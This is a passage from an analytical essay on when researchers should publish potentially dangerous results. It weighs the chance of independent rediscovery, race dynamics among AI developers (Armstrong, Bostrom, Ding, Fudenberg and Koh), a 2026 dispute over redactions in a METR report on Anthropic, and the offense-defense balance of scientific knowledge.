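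In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) looked for multiples among more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as the same discovery if each had independently displaced the same older paper in later citations. This is a loose test, since two papers can make a third obsolete without reporting the same discovery. Their results support Merton's view that discoveries come from their historical setting more than from individual genius. But Merton's model also predicted that multiples would follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events that happen at a steady average rate. Li and colleagues instead found a long tail, in which a few discoveries had very many co-discoverers. This suggests that a researcher estimating λ can learn little about a particular result from an average across science.

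The archive of protein structures that Hill and Stein used in their work on rushed research allows a more direct measurement. Scientists deposit a finished structure there, and it stays hidden until publication, usually two to six months later. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) searched for cases in which a second team deposited the same structure while the first team's was still hidden. They found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. The chance that a given team would lose such a race was about 3%.

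New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of research on the subject, supposes that a project takes a year and has a 2–3% chance of being scooped in that time. If a scientist drops the idea and the risk stays the same every year, the chance that nobody else has published it after twenty years is between 54% and 67%.

That may overstate the chance that a withheld result stays undiscovered. The 3% in the protein archive covers only the months between deposit and publication. If the typical wait is four months and the risk stays at 3% in each four-month period, the annual risk is nearly 9%, and the chance of twenty years without rediscovery falls to about 16%.

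Both calculations treat all ideas alike, but rivals pursue some ideas much more than others. The review reports that the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, and that scientists tend to choose proteins whose importance is clear in advance. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being found each year, as the review suggests, only 12% of such ideas would remain unfound after twenty years.

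The ideas most likely to remain undiscovered are those whose importance becomes clear only in hindsight. The mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years, and nobody he asked in America could help. When contact with Soviet mathematicians became easier around 1990, he learned that they had worked extensively on such problems.

If everyone in the field can see that a dangerous method would be powerful, several groups are probably looking for it, and withholding it will not keep it secret for long. If a researcher instead stumbled on the danger while studying a subject that interests few others, she may be the only person in a position to reveal it for decades, so her decision whether to publish matters far more.

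### When a published result goes unused

The estimates so far equate finding a result with being able to use it. Theorists in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, worry that an insight into how intelligent systems work could help people build more powerful ones before anyone can make them safe. One of these theorists has argued that the gap between finding a result and using it protects most research from misuse, because by default nobody cares about a new result.

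Most papers have very few readers who would go to any trouble to use them. Turning a theoretical idea into something that works takes months, often requires further insights, and usually fails. Practitioners know this, so they ignore new theory until someone demonstrates that it works. Publishing the theory therefore has little effect on what they build, but publishing an impressive demonstration can have a large effect. A famous author can also draw attention to an idea before anyone has shown that it works.

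The theorist guessed that publishing every insight a technology needs, without a demonstration, might shorten the wait for someone else to build it by about 20%, and that publishing 95% of the insights might shorten it by 10%. Merton gives some historical support for the general idea. He notes that scientists have often published findings that nobody noticed until someone else made the same discovery.

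The author accepts two limits to the argument. It does not cover a result that would give a large and immediate advantage to anyone who tried it, since then even a few readers are too many. It also restricts what the researcher can do later, because if she relies on obscurity today and gives a spectacular demonstration in five years, people will go back and read her old papers.

The argument that few people will notice the paper also seems to defeat itself, since a paper that nobody cares about will not do any good either. The best answer is that the audiences for good uses and for misuse may differ. A paper on an obscure safety problem could reach the thirty people who work on that problem and almost nobody else. In that case *m* is higher for the good uses, but the researcher should be able to say who those thirty people are.

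Another reply is that the few capable people who are trying to build something new, and who know which part is missing, will search literature that everyone else ignores. They can recognise the missing part without a demonstration. The theorist who proposed the argument largely conceded this point.

The reply is consistent with how λ is calculated, because rivals' rates are added together and one fast rival can outweigh many slow ones. Suppose a paper would raise the yearly rates of a thousand ordinary readers by 0.00001 each, and one pioneer's yearly rate from 0.2 to 0.5. The readers together add 0.01 to λ, while the pioneer adds 0.3. Counting only the pioneer, the chance that nobody builds the dangerous thing within three years drops from 55% to 22%. A low citation count is therefore weak evidence of safety, and it is more useful to ask who would be looking for the result and whether they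 could find it.

### A run of harmless papers

A researcher who follows the "nobody cares" rule will publish nearly everything, since nearly every paper is harmless on its own. Eventually she combines a new insight with her earlier work and realizes that together they are dangerous. She withholds the new insight, but the earlier work is already public, and anyone who reads it in the right way may be able to work out the missing piece.

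This problem is easy to underestimate. Suppose a dangerous method has five parts, which rivals must work out one after another, and each part takes them a year on average (λ = 1). The table shows the chance that no rival has the complete method after three years, by the number of parts the researcher has already published.

| Parts already published | Chance that no rival has the whole method after three years |
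|---|---|
| 0 | 82% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 5 | 0% |

Withholding the fifth paper, which would alarm a reviewer because it completes the method, leaves only a 5% chance that others won't find the method within three years. The first four papers, which looked harmless, had already lowered that chance by 77 percentage points.

A case-by-case assessment can still get this right if it counts how each early paper affects the time remaining. In practice, people tend to ask whether anyone could do harm with the paper today, and for the first four papers the answer is no.

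The table assumes that rivals keep working at the same pace, but they might not. Bergstrom and colleagues show that publishing partial results can slow down the solution of a problem. Once someone has published the easy stages and taken the credit for them, a scientist who would have solved the whole problem may decide that the remaining credit is not worth the effort. A half-finished method, such as a software library that lacks its last few functions, may also be of little use. But a researcher would need some reason to think her own rivals would be discouraged, because partial results also save them work.

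Before publishing her first paper, a researcher can list the parts that a dangerous method would probably need, then check the list again before each later paper. The list has to include what other people have published, since her rivals will read those papers too. This is rougher but more practical than the proposal that she privately work out the whole path to the dangerous result and publish no step along it, because anyone who can map the whole path has already done much of the work of reaching the result.

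### "It's already public" and "only I could have found it"

A second discovery of the same result can matter a great deal if nobody noticed the first. Researchers often overlook this when they say that a result is already public, as if that settled the matter. Merton criticised a similar habit in people who thought that when several scientists independently made the same discovery, all but one of them were superfluous. They assumed that a discovery is either redundant or not, "once and for all", whatever the circumstances.

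Republishing known facts can also add to what others would find anyway. A fact may appear in an old thesis, a well-read journal, a clear tutorial or a program that anyone can run, and more people can use it at each stage. Someone who turns the thesis into a tutorial therefore has *m* above zero, even though every fact in it was already public.

Earlier publication is still good evidence that *m* is low. If people have discussed an idea openly for years and nobody has taken it up, one more mention by an ordinary author will probably change little. This evidence is weaker if the author has a large following or adds a demonstration that the idea had lacked.

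Secrecy is also a matter of degree. Ablon warns against sorting flaws into only "alive" and "dead", because there are several states in between. For example, a program's maker may have fixed a flaw in the latest version while many people still run an older one.

The opposite mistake is to think that nobody else could have found the result. A researcher who has spent years on a problem knows how hard it was for her but very little about how close other people are. Merton thought that a considerable number of less talented scientists would, between them, eventually make even a genius's discoveries. The researcher may also overestimate the effect of publishing her result. Most papers change very little, and a researcher who forgets this will withhold harmless work that would have helped somebody.

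But scientists can also overestimate how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the chance that a competitor would beat them between submission and publication. The average answer was 27%, about nine times the rate in the archive, and it was still too high when Hill and Stein compared it with the most similar real cases. A scientist with this bias will set λ too high, conclude that withholding is pointless, and publish something that would have stayed secret for years.

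A researcher's intuition can lead her to overestimate or underestimate how much her result adds. She should therefore start with facts that don't depend on intuition: how many groups have the equipment and skills to find the result, whether any of them have published work that would lead to it, and how long the discovery has been possible.

The answer to the last question also gives a crude estimate of λ. If all the ingredients have been available for ten years and she is the first to combine them, one discovery in ten years suggests a λ of about 0.1 per year, and silence has roughly a 74% chance of lasting another three years. If the work depended on an instrument that came on the market six months ago, one discovery in half a year suggests a λ of about 2, and the chance of silence lasting three years is well under 1%. A single discovery is very weak evidence for a rate, and a burst of new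 interest in the field would make the ten-year estimate too low. But the two estimates are so far apart that, even with a large error in either, they would still lead her to different conclusions about whether silence can last.

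## Estimating the chance of a race and what publication does to it

Rivals in a race may use a result before anyone has tested it properly, so a paper that would do good in a calmer field can do harm in theirs. A researcher who has estimated *m*, the share of a result's effects that her paper would cause, therefore also needs to estimate *r*, her probability that a race is under way or will start.

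An invented example shows how the two numbers combine. Suppose the result does 20 units of good if there is no race (*b* = 20) and 100 units of harm if there is one (*c* = 100). The paper also brings a small benefit that does not depend on *m*, such as the experience her students gain by writing it (*k* = 1). If withholding is worth 0, publishing is worth:

*k* + *m*[(1 − *r*)*b* − *rc*]

The square brackets contain the expected value of the result itself, which is the gain weighted by the chance of no race, minus the loss weighted by the chance of one. With the numbers filled in, the formula becomes:

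1 + *m*(20 − 120*r*)

The part in brackets is zero when *r* = *b*/(*b* + *c*) = 20/120 = 1/6, or about 17%. If *m* is large, *k* hardly matters and this is roughly the break-even probability. (At *m* = 1, the exact figure is 17.5%.)

| Race probability | Value of publishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 + 8*m* | Publish, whatever *m* is |
| 0.2 | 1 − 4*m* | Withhold if *m* is above 0.25 |
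| 0.3 | 1 − 16*m* | Withhold if *m* is above 0.0625 |

A bigger insight makes the decision matter more, but whether that favors publishing depends on *r*. Suppose the researcher learns that nobody else is close to her result, so that *m* is 0.8 rather than the 0.2 she had assumed. If *r* is 0.1, the value of publishing rises from 2.6 to 7.4. If *r* is 0.3, it falls from −2.2 to −11.8. The importance of the work is therefore not a reason to publish or withhold it until she has at least a rough estimate of *r*.

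A minor result can be worth publishing even when the chance of a race is well above one in six. At *m* = 0.05, for example, publishing is still worth 0.2 when *r* is 0.3. Below *m* = 0.01, publishing is better than withholding even if a race is certain.

The formula uses a single *m*, but the good and the harm may need separate values. With those from the earlier example of a three-year defence and a twenty-year treatment, about 25% for the good and 55% for the harm, publishing is worth:

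1 + 0.25 × 20(1 − *r*) − 0.55 × 100*r* = 6 − 60*r*

The break-even probability is then only 10%.

Her value for *r* will be a rough judgment. A feeling of being in a race is weak evidence, as the overestimates in Hill and Stein's survey of structural biologists showed. It is better to ask whether coming first brings a much greater reward than coming second, and whether anyone could finish sooner by skipping precautions. If either answer is no, rivals may compete hard without being tempted to take dangerous risks.

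### When the paper changes the chance of a race

So far *r* has been like the weather, something the researcher can forecast but not affect. In fact her own decision may change it.

Publication can start a race by showing that something works. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Before the Soviet Union launched it in October 1957, each superpower knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the Americans underestimated Soviet progress and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. He made it one after the launch, and the United States put up its own satellite four months later. Watching Sputnik pass overhead taught American engineers very little about building rockets, so in the terms used here, *m* was close to zero and the launch affected the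 race through *r*.

Silence can also start a race if rivals take it as a sign that there is something worth hiding, for example when a group that used to publish every few months suddenly stops. Rumours may be enough to start one. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

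The researcher therefore needs two race probabilities, *r*₁ if she publishes and *r*₀ if she withholds. She also needs an estimate of *L*, the loss that a race would cause even if she kept her result to herself, because rivals would be rushing all their other work too. Publishing is then worth:

*k* + *m*[(1 − *r*₁)*b* − *r*₁*c*] − (*r*₁ − *r*₀)*L*

There is no *m* in the last term because *r*₁ − *r*₀ is already the difference that her decision makes.

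Suppose *m* is 0.5 and *L* is 100, and that publication would raise the chance of a race from 10% to 15%. If she ignored this effect and used 10% throughout, she would value publication at 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5. Using 15% for the result's own effects lowers that to 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The extra chance of a race subtracts another 0.05 × 100 = 5, for a total of −3. She should withhold the result, even though 15% is below the break-even probability of one in six. With these numbers, publication stops being worthwhile once it raises the chance of a race by about three percentage points.

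Now suppose that withholding makes a race more likely, with a 25% chance if she withholds and 20% if she publishes. Apart from its effect on the chance of a race, publishing is worth 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1. The lower chance of a race adds 5, so publishing is better by 4.

A paper with no technical value to anyone can still do harm by making a race more likely. If *m* is zero, the formula reduces to 1 − 100(*r*₁ − *r*₀), so a rise of one percentage point in the chance of a race cancels the whole benefit. Press releases and filmed demonstrations can carry the same risk, even if they contain nothing a rival could copy.

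Ding's paper models mathematically how a well-meant disclosure can spur on a rival. In the model, a company finds proof that its technology is dangerous and can warn the people who would defend against it, for instance by fixing vulnerable software. The warning includes no technical instructions and no mention of the company's progress. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so a rival that hears the warning may conclude that it is falling behind.

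In Ding's numerical example, the rival gains 10 by speeding up if the company is advanced, and nothing if it isn't. Speeding up also reduces its payoff by 3, or by 6 if it knows that the danger is real. Once it knows, speeding up is worthwhile only if it is at least 60% confident that the company is advanced. Of the companies with proof of danger, 70% are advanced, so if the law made all of them publish, the rival would speed up every time.

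When warnings are voluntary, advanced companies stay silent more often because they have more to lose if a rival tries to catch up. This makes a warning weaker evidence of progress. In equilibrium, a rival that hears a warning is exactly 60% confident that the company is advanced, and speeds up about 61% of the time.

Those figures assume that a warning is worth 4 to the company before costs, mostly because of an outside reward such as a subsidy. If a larger reward raises this to 7, the company warns more often, but the rival speeds up after every warning, and the warnings make an accident more likely overall. Ding proves that without outside rewards, voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident. The company would suffer in the accident too, so it would issue a warning only if the protection outweighed the danger from the rival speeding up.

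Academic researchers rarely meet that condition, because publishing brings them jobs, grants and reputation. A scientist's willingness to publish is therefore poor evidence that publishing is safe, even if she cares about safety.

It is hard to tell how often real rivals behave like the one in the model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased AI model had found serious flaws in widely used software, and soon after, OpenAI expanded its own programme of restricted access to AI for cybersecurity. Ding says it is impossible to establish from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans. Anthropic had also published some of the model's test scores, so competitors did not have to infer its progress from the warning.

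### When the race is already under way

If a race is certainly on, *r* is 1 and the first formula reduces to 1 − 100*m*. The researcher should then withhold anything with *m* above 0.01, which would cover a lot of research. That rule is too crude, because *c* averages over everyone who might use the result. Once a race has begun, she needs to ask who would advance, and how fast.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams drop precautions in response to one another. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's technology works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

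A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Ability mostly decides the race when the parameter μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting corners when μ is small.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium in each of three states of knowledge. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can benefit by changing only its own choice.

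Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team's expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But there is a 1/*n* chance that it would have won anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster likelier by ε, so its expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, all teams choose complete safety.

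If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks to make up for their weakness, but strong teams don't need to. The most capable team still wins, so disaster is likely only when every team is weak.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the important quantity is the leader's advantage over the runner-up, Δ (delta). To draw level, the runner-up would have to be less safe than the leader by Δ, so winning would be worth *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. If the leader were any more careful than that, the runner-up would be tempted to overtake.

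The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know their own positions. A team that doesn't know where it stands has a fair chance of winning without being reckless, so it has something to lose by taking risks. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on the race. In the last row, where enmity is moderate and cutting corners gains a lot, the race is safer when teams know each other's positions than when each team knows only its own.

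In the model, a paper's effect also depends on who can use it. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.6, so its safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. A paper that raises only the runner-up's capability by 0.3 halves the gap and increases the chance of disaster to 70%. If it raises only the leader's capability by 0.3, the chance falls to 10%. If it helps both equally, the chance stays at 40%, though in reality the technology would arrive sooner and leave everyone else less time to prepare.

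A scientist who works for the leader can usually expect her paper to help the other competitors, since her own team already has the result. An outsider's paper will mostly help whoever has the money and equipment to use it, which may well be the leader.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. So a paper that helps a laggard catch up may make the laggard less desperate and the leader more nervous. We can't infer from a laboratory game which effect would be larger among companies or governments.

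### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption for a race between two states. In their version, a state whose score is ahead by *g* wins with probability:

1/(1 + exp(−*dg*))

The number *d* measures how decisive a small lead is. (The paper calls it *m*, but it is unrelated to marginal contribution.) If *d* is 0, the race is a coin toss. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 73% of the time if *d* is 5, and 98% if *d* is 20.

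More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a few corners then raises the chance of victory more. Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. They may learn that they are far apart, in which case they compete less, or that they are close, in which case both cut corners. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulation, which has high enmity, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until *d* reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. As in the original model, a race in which states don't know even their own capability is never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own.

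A researcher therefore takes less of a risk by revealing her side's progress when the field is young and nobody knows what will work. Decisiveness rises as progress becomes predictable. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this happened with the atomic bomb, as estimates of the uranium required grew more precise.

They also consider races in which the losing side carries out dangerous tests too, as the United States did with a failed satellite launch in December 1957. Each side then benefits less from its own caution, so both become less careful. A researcher who counted only the likely winner's behaviour would underestimate the risk.

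The intercontinental missile race of the 1950s is their example of the danger of secrecy. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". The Americans rushed to catch up. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. If the Soviet Union had credibly revealed how few missiles it had, the race might have been slower.

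South Africa, the contrasting example, built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s and had six by 1990, without setting off a race with its rivals. The Sputnik launch shows how a race can start when two close competitors can see each other's progress. The fourth case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers mostly accept help with civilian nuclear technology instead of trying to catch up.

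These cases fit the model neatly, but they illustrate it more than they test it, because there is only one for each combination of wide or narrow gap and public or private knowledge. The missile race owed as much to a false public claim as to secrecy. South Africa's rivals may have lacked the means to race, whatever they knew.

Both models fix the number of competitors from the start, so they cannot be used to predict whether a publication would bring in new ones. They therefore help to estimate how bad a race would be (*c* and *L*), but not *r*. In both models, publishing only reveals who is ahead, whereas a real paper may also teach competitors a method.

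### Sharing a method can use up the leader's lead

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom examines what happens when developers share their methods. At the time, most leading AI developers still presented their latest work at conferences. If everyone has the same algorithms, competitors differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. Bostrom expects this to prevent the leader from doing two things for safety that a comfortable advantage would allow.

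A developer can use its lead to pause. Suppose that designing and testing the controls for an advanced AI system takes six months, and that nobody can do this work until the rest of the system is finished. A developer that is a year ahead can do the work and still be first, but one that is only a month ahead will lose its place to someone less careful. The chance that at least one developer would go ahead without the controls rises with the number of close competitors.

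The other is to accept a weaker system. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead might use the slow version while working to speed it up, but in a close race this would mean giving up the lead.

This is a strong argument against sharing methods late in a dangerous race, but only if the leader would use its lead to work on safety. A leader that uses every month of its advantage to get further ahead is no safer than a close competitor, so narrowing the gap does much less harm. The researcher therefore has to judge the leader's character. The basic race models leave this out by assuming that every team thinks a disaster equally bad. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption in an extension of their model and find that a state becomes less careful when its rival minds a disaster less.

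Bostrom notes that if the critical stage is still far off, whatever a developer publishes today will probably have spread everywhere by then, so early openness need not make the race any closer in its final stage. A developer could publish freely at first and stop later. But an openness policy that a developer can reverse is not a credible promise to share the eventual benefits, and such a promise is one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

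He also distinguishes between kinds of openness by developers. Sharing safety techniques seems clearly good to him, provided it doesn't reveal too much else, and openness about goals is generally welcome. Openness about source code and scientific ideas can make a race closer. He expects openness about capabilities to have mixed effects, because it helps society prepare but may provoke competitors.

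### How publishing can calm a race

Publication can end a race, but only if the teams are competing for the result itself. If two teams are hurrying to be first to publish the same protein structure, neither has a reason to hurry once one of them has published it. If people are racing to build something with the result, the race may continue after publication, with less work left to do.

Publication can also persuade rivals to give up. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) reviews earlier work in which a firm may disclose its progress to signal strength and commitment, or to drive out competitors who dislike risk. In Ding's model, the rival speeds up because it still has a chance to catch up. If the company's lead were too large for that, the same news would discourage the rival. A researcher who hopes to discourage rivals by publishing should therefore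 be fairly sure that the rivals are far behind, because a close rival will speed up instead.

Sharing can also lower enmity. Bostrom suggests that developers who expect to benefit from a new technology even if somebody else builds it first have less reason to put speed before safety. In the race model with two teams and μ = 2, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduced the chance of disaster from 42% to 23% when both teams had full information. A long habit of sharing might have such an effect, though a single paper is unlikely to.

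Rivals may also need to see each other's progress in order to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a steady rate, regardless of what they do. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold back out of self-interest. At intermediate risk, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

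Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can hide its latest capabilities for a fixed time. The longer the delay, the further a cheating firm can get before the other notices, so restraint becomes harder to sustain. This is a good argument for publishing how capable a system is, but not for publishing how to build one, since a firm can check whether its rival is keeping to a slow pace without learning the rival's methods.

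A paper showing that a technology is more dangerous than people thought could help in a similar way. In this model, a higher risk of disaster favours restraint, so convincing evidence of danger might lead firms to hold back instead of racing. But the firms in the model already know the risk, and real firms may not believe the evidence.

The argument that publication can calm a race is strongest when a researcher can reveal her side's position without revealing its methods, and when her rivals either greatly overestimate her side or would slow down if they could trust it to do the same. If she expects publication to make a race less likely, she should enter a negative value for *r*₁ − *r*₀ in the formula and say which rival she expects to behave differently.

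### The redacted evidence about Anthropic's progress

A dispute in late 2026 involved the difference between revealing how far along a developer is and revealing how it got there. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because rival developers could use the confidential details to move faster.

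Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied and confirmed the main findings. The company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. White declined to supply the missing evidence, and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

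The redactions lower *m* for the harmful uses, because rivals cannot copy a method they haven't seen. They reduce *r* much less, because competitors still learn that Anthropic's progress has sped up and that AI is probably the main reason. In Ding's model, this kind of news leads the rival to speed up. Anthropic could have avoided that effect only by keeping the conclusions secret too, and then neither the public nor other developers would have known how fast the technology was moving.

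The company also has a commercial interest in the redactions, and White's letter describes the information as "highly commercially sensitive". A company worried about a dangerous race would remove many of the same passages as one worried only about its profits, so outsiders cannot work out the motive from the redactions alone. If Anthropic wants to preserve its lead so that it has room to be cautious, it should be able to show that it is being cautious. White mentions voluntary steps towards principles that include a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves.

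On 4 December, the same day as White's letter, Byrne (2026) asked for the full report again, but in confidence and by 11 December. He wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI firms were putting competition ahead of public safety. His request greatly weakens the argument from acceleration, because a parliamentary committee does not build AI models, and the evidence could speed up Anthropic's rivals only if it leaked. If the chance of a leak were 2%, the expected harm from helping rivals would be about a fiftieth of what it would be if the evidence were published. The committee could still check whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

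## Results that help both the danger and the protection against it

A researcher who publishes a result can't choose who reads it, and someone planning an attack can learn from the same page as someone planning a defence. By contrast, a committee of MPs would read METR's evidence only to check a company's account of itself.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains what determines whether a result does more to help deliberate misuse or protection against it. The framework covers only these two effects, so it is only one part of the decision. A paper that makes attacks slightly easier may still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

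How much publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. (Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the chance that another scientist would publish it.) It also depends on whether attackers could use the knowledge. They have to come across the paper and understand it, and they may need money and skills that it doesn't supply.

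Attackers can sometimes use knowledge meant for defence. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, an AI model that writes fake news, partly so that people could learn to detect it. When the team used its detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many of them. Anyone with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way, which is a reason not to release it freely.

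Warning defenders about a weakness is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows about this one, but it helps little when there is only one obvious way to misuse the technology. Defenders also need somebody to work on a fix, an effective fix to be possible, and people to adopt it. Attackers don't face these hurdles.

### The readers who gain most

A publication makes the most difference to people who are able to apply a result but not to find it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Some invented figures show why it lies in the middle:

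| Reader | Chance of being able to use the result if it is public | Chance of having it anyway | Difference made by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | 3% | 0% | 3 points |
| Skilled criminal group | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| State weapons programme | 95% | 85% | 10 points |

The zone depends on the kind of knowledge. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, the state almost certainly wouldn't have it without publication, so it gains the most from publication. If the paper comes with a program that carries out the attack automatically, the amateur's chance of using the discovery rises to nearly 100%.

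Different parts of one publication can help different people. In AI research, a new insight matters most to capable groups that had just missed it. Code matters more to less capable groups, since capable ones could write their own from the paper. The trained model helps people who can't afford to train one. Leaving out the code may therefore stop a criminal group, though it does little to stop a state.

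People who favour publication often point out that hostile governments could do the work themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that this considers only the most capable attackers. The defenders may also be able to find the result without publication. Large technology companies often have to build the defences against AI misuse on their own platforms, and they employ many AI researchers. If they would have found the result anyway and the likely attackers are small groups, publication helps the attack much more than the defence.

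### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

Computer security has a strong tradition of disclosure, and the framework helps explain why it works there. A programmer can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and the fix removes the flaw completely. Automatic updates deliver the fix to users, or a website's owner changes the code once for everybody. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. So publishing the flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, at least after the software's maker has had time to prepare a fix.

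In 2003, a computer security researcher published a weakness in the locks of many large buildings, where each tenant's key opens one door and a master key opens them all. He showed how to work out the master key from an ordinary one, and locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing the method. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system in each building and give up the convenience of a master key.

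Some dangers don't have even an expensive remedy. A blueprint for a centrifuge that enriches uranium helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. (Shevlane and Dafoe note that the spread of nuclear weapons can deter attacks, which complicates the comparison of harm and benefit.) Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so a paper on how to make one may do little to help defenders.

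Shevlane and Dafoe think that misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, which are difficult to change. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The criminals exploited the way people recognise each other by voice, a habit that a software update can't change. A system to detect fake voices might require surveillance of calls and would sometimes mistake real voices for fake ones.

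They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing computer security research. They base this on the nature of the weaknesses, and few measurements exist yet to test it for newer systems. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that no public benchmark yet measures the balance between attack and defence for AI systems that carry out research on their own.

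### How much danger is a gain in protection worth?

A researcher may conclude that her paper helps the danger more than the protection and still not know whether to publish it, because the danger was already growing and other people's research may help the danger by an even wider margin.

AI alignment theorists have discussed a simple model of this problem. Dangerous knowledge builds up until somebody can create the dangerous thing, which takes another *D* units. The outcome is good if protective knowledge has grown by at least *P* units by then. Nobody knows *D* or *P*. For each unit of dangerous knowledge, the rest of the world produces *R* units of protective knowledge. (This *R* is unrelated to the race probability, *r*.)

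Without the paper, the world produces *D* dangerous units before the danger arrives, and therefore *RD* protective ones. Now suppose the paper adds *x* protective units and *y* dangerous ones. The rest of the world has only *D* − *y* dangerous units left to produce, so the total protection when the danger arrives is:

*x* + *R*(*D* − *y*) = *RD* + (*x* − *Ry*)

Publishing therefore changes the protection at the critical moment by *x* − *Ry*, and it helps if *x*/*y* is greater than *R*. The researcher doesn't need to know how far away the danger is, because the change doesn't depend on *D*.

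Suppose *R* is 0.1, *D* is 100, and the world produces 10 dangerous units a year:

| Paper | Protection when the danger arrives | Years until the danger arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 10 |
| *x* = 1, *y* = 4 | 1 + 0.1 × 96 = 10.6 | 9.6 |
| *x* = 1, *y* = 20 | 1 + 0.1 × 80 = 9 | 8 |

Publishing the paper with *y* = 4 helps, even though it adds four units of danger and only one of protection. Other research would have added those four units of danger anyway, with only 0.4 units of protection. Publishing the paper with *y* = 20 does harm, because it adds one unit of protection and replaces research that would have added two.

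A change this small affects the outcome only if *P* is very close to 10. If the researcher thinks *P* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 50, the chance of a good outcome is 20% without either paper. The paper with *y* = 4 raises it to 21.2%, and the one with *y* = 20 lowers it to 18%.

Both *x* and *y* should include only what people wouldn't find without the paper. Suppose *m* is 0.8 for the protective part of the more dangerous paper and 0.2 for the dangerous part, because attackers would probably discover that part themselves. The paper then adds 0.8 protective units and 4 dangerous ones, so protection changes by 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4, and she should publish it after all.

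### Where the ratio rule goes wrong

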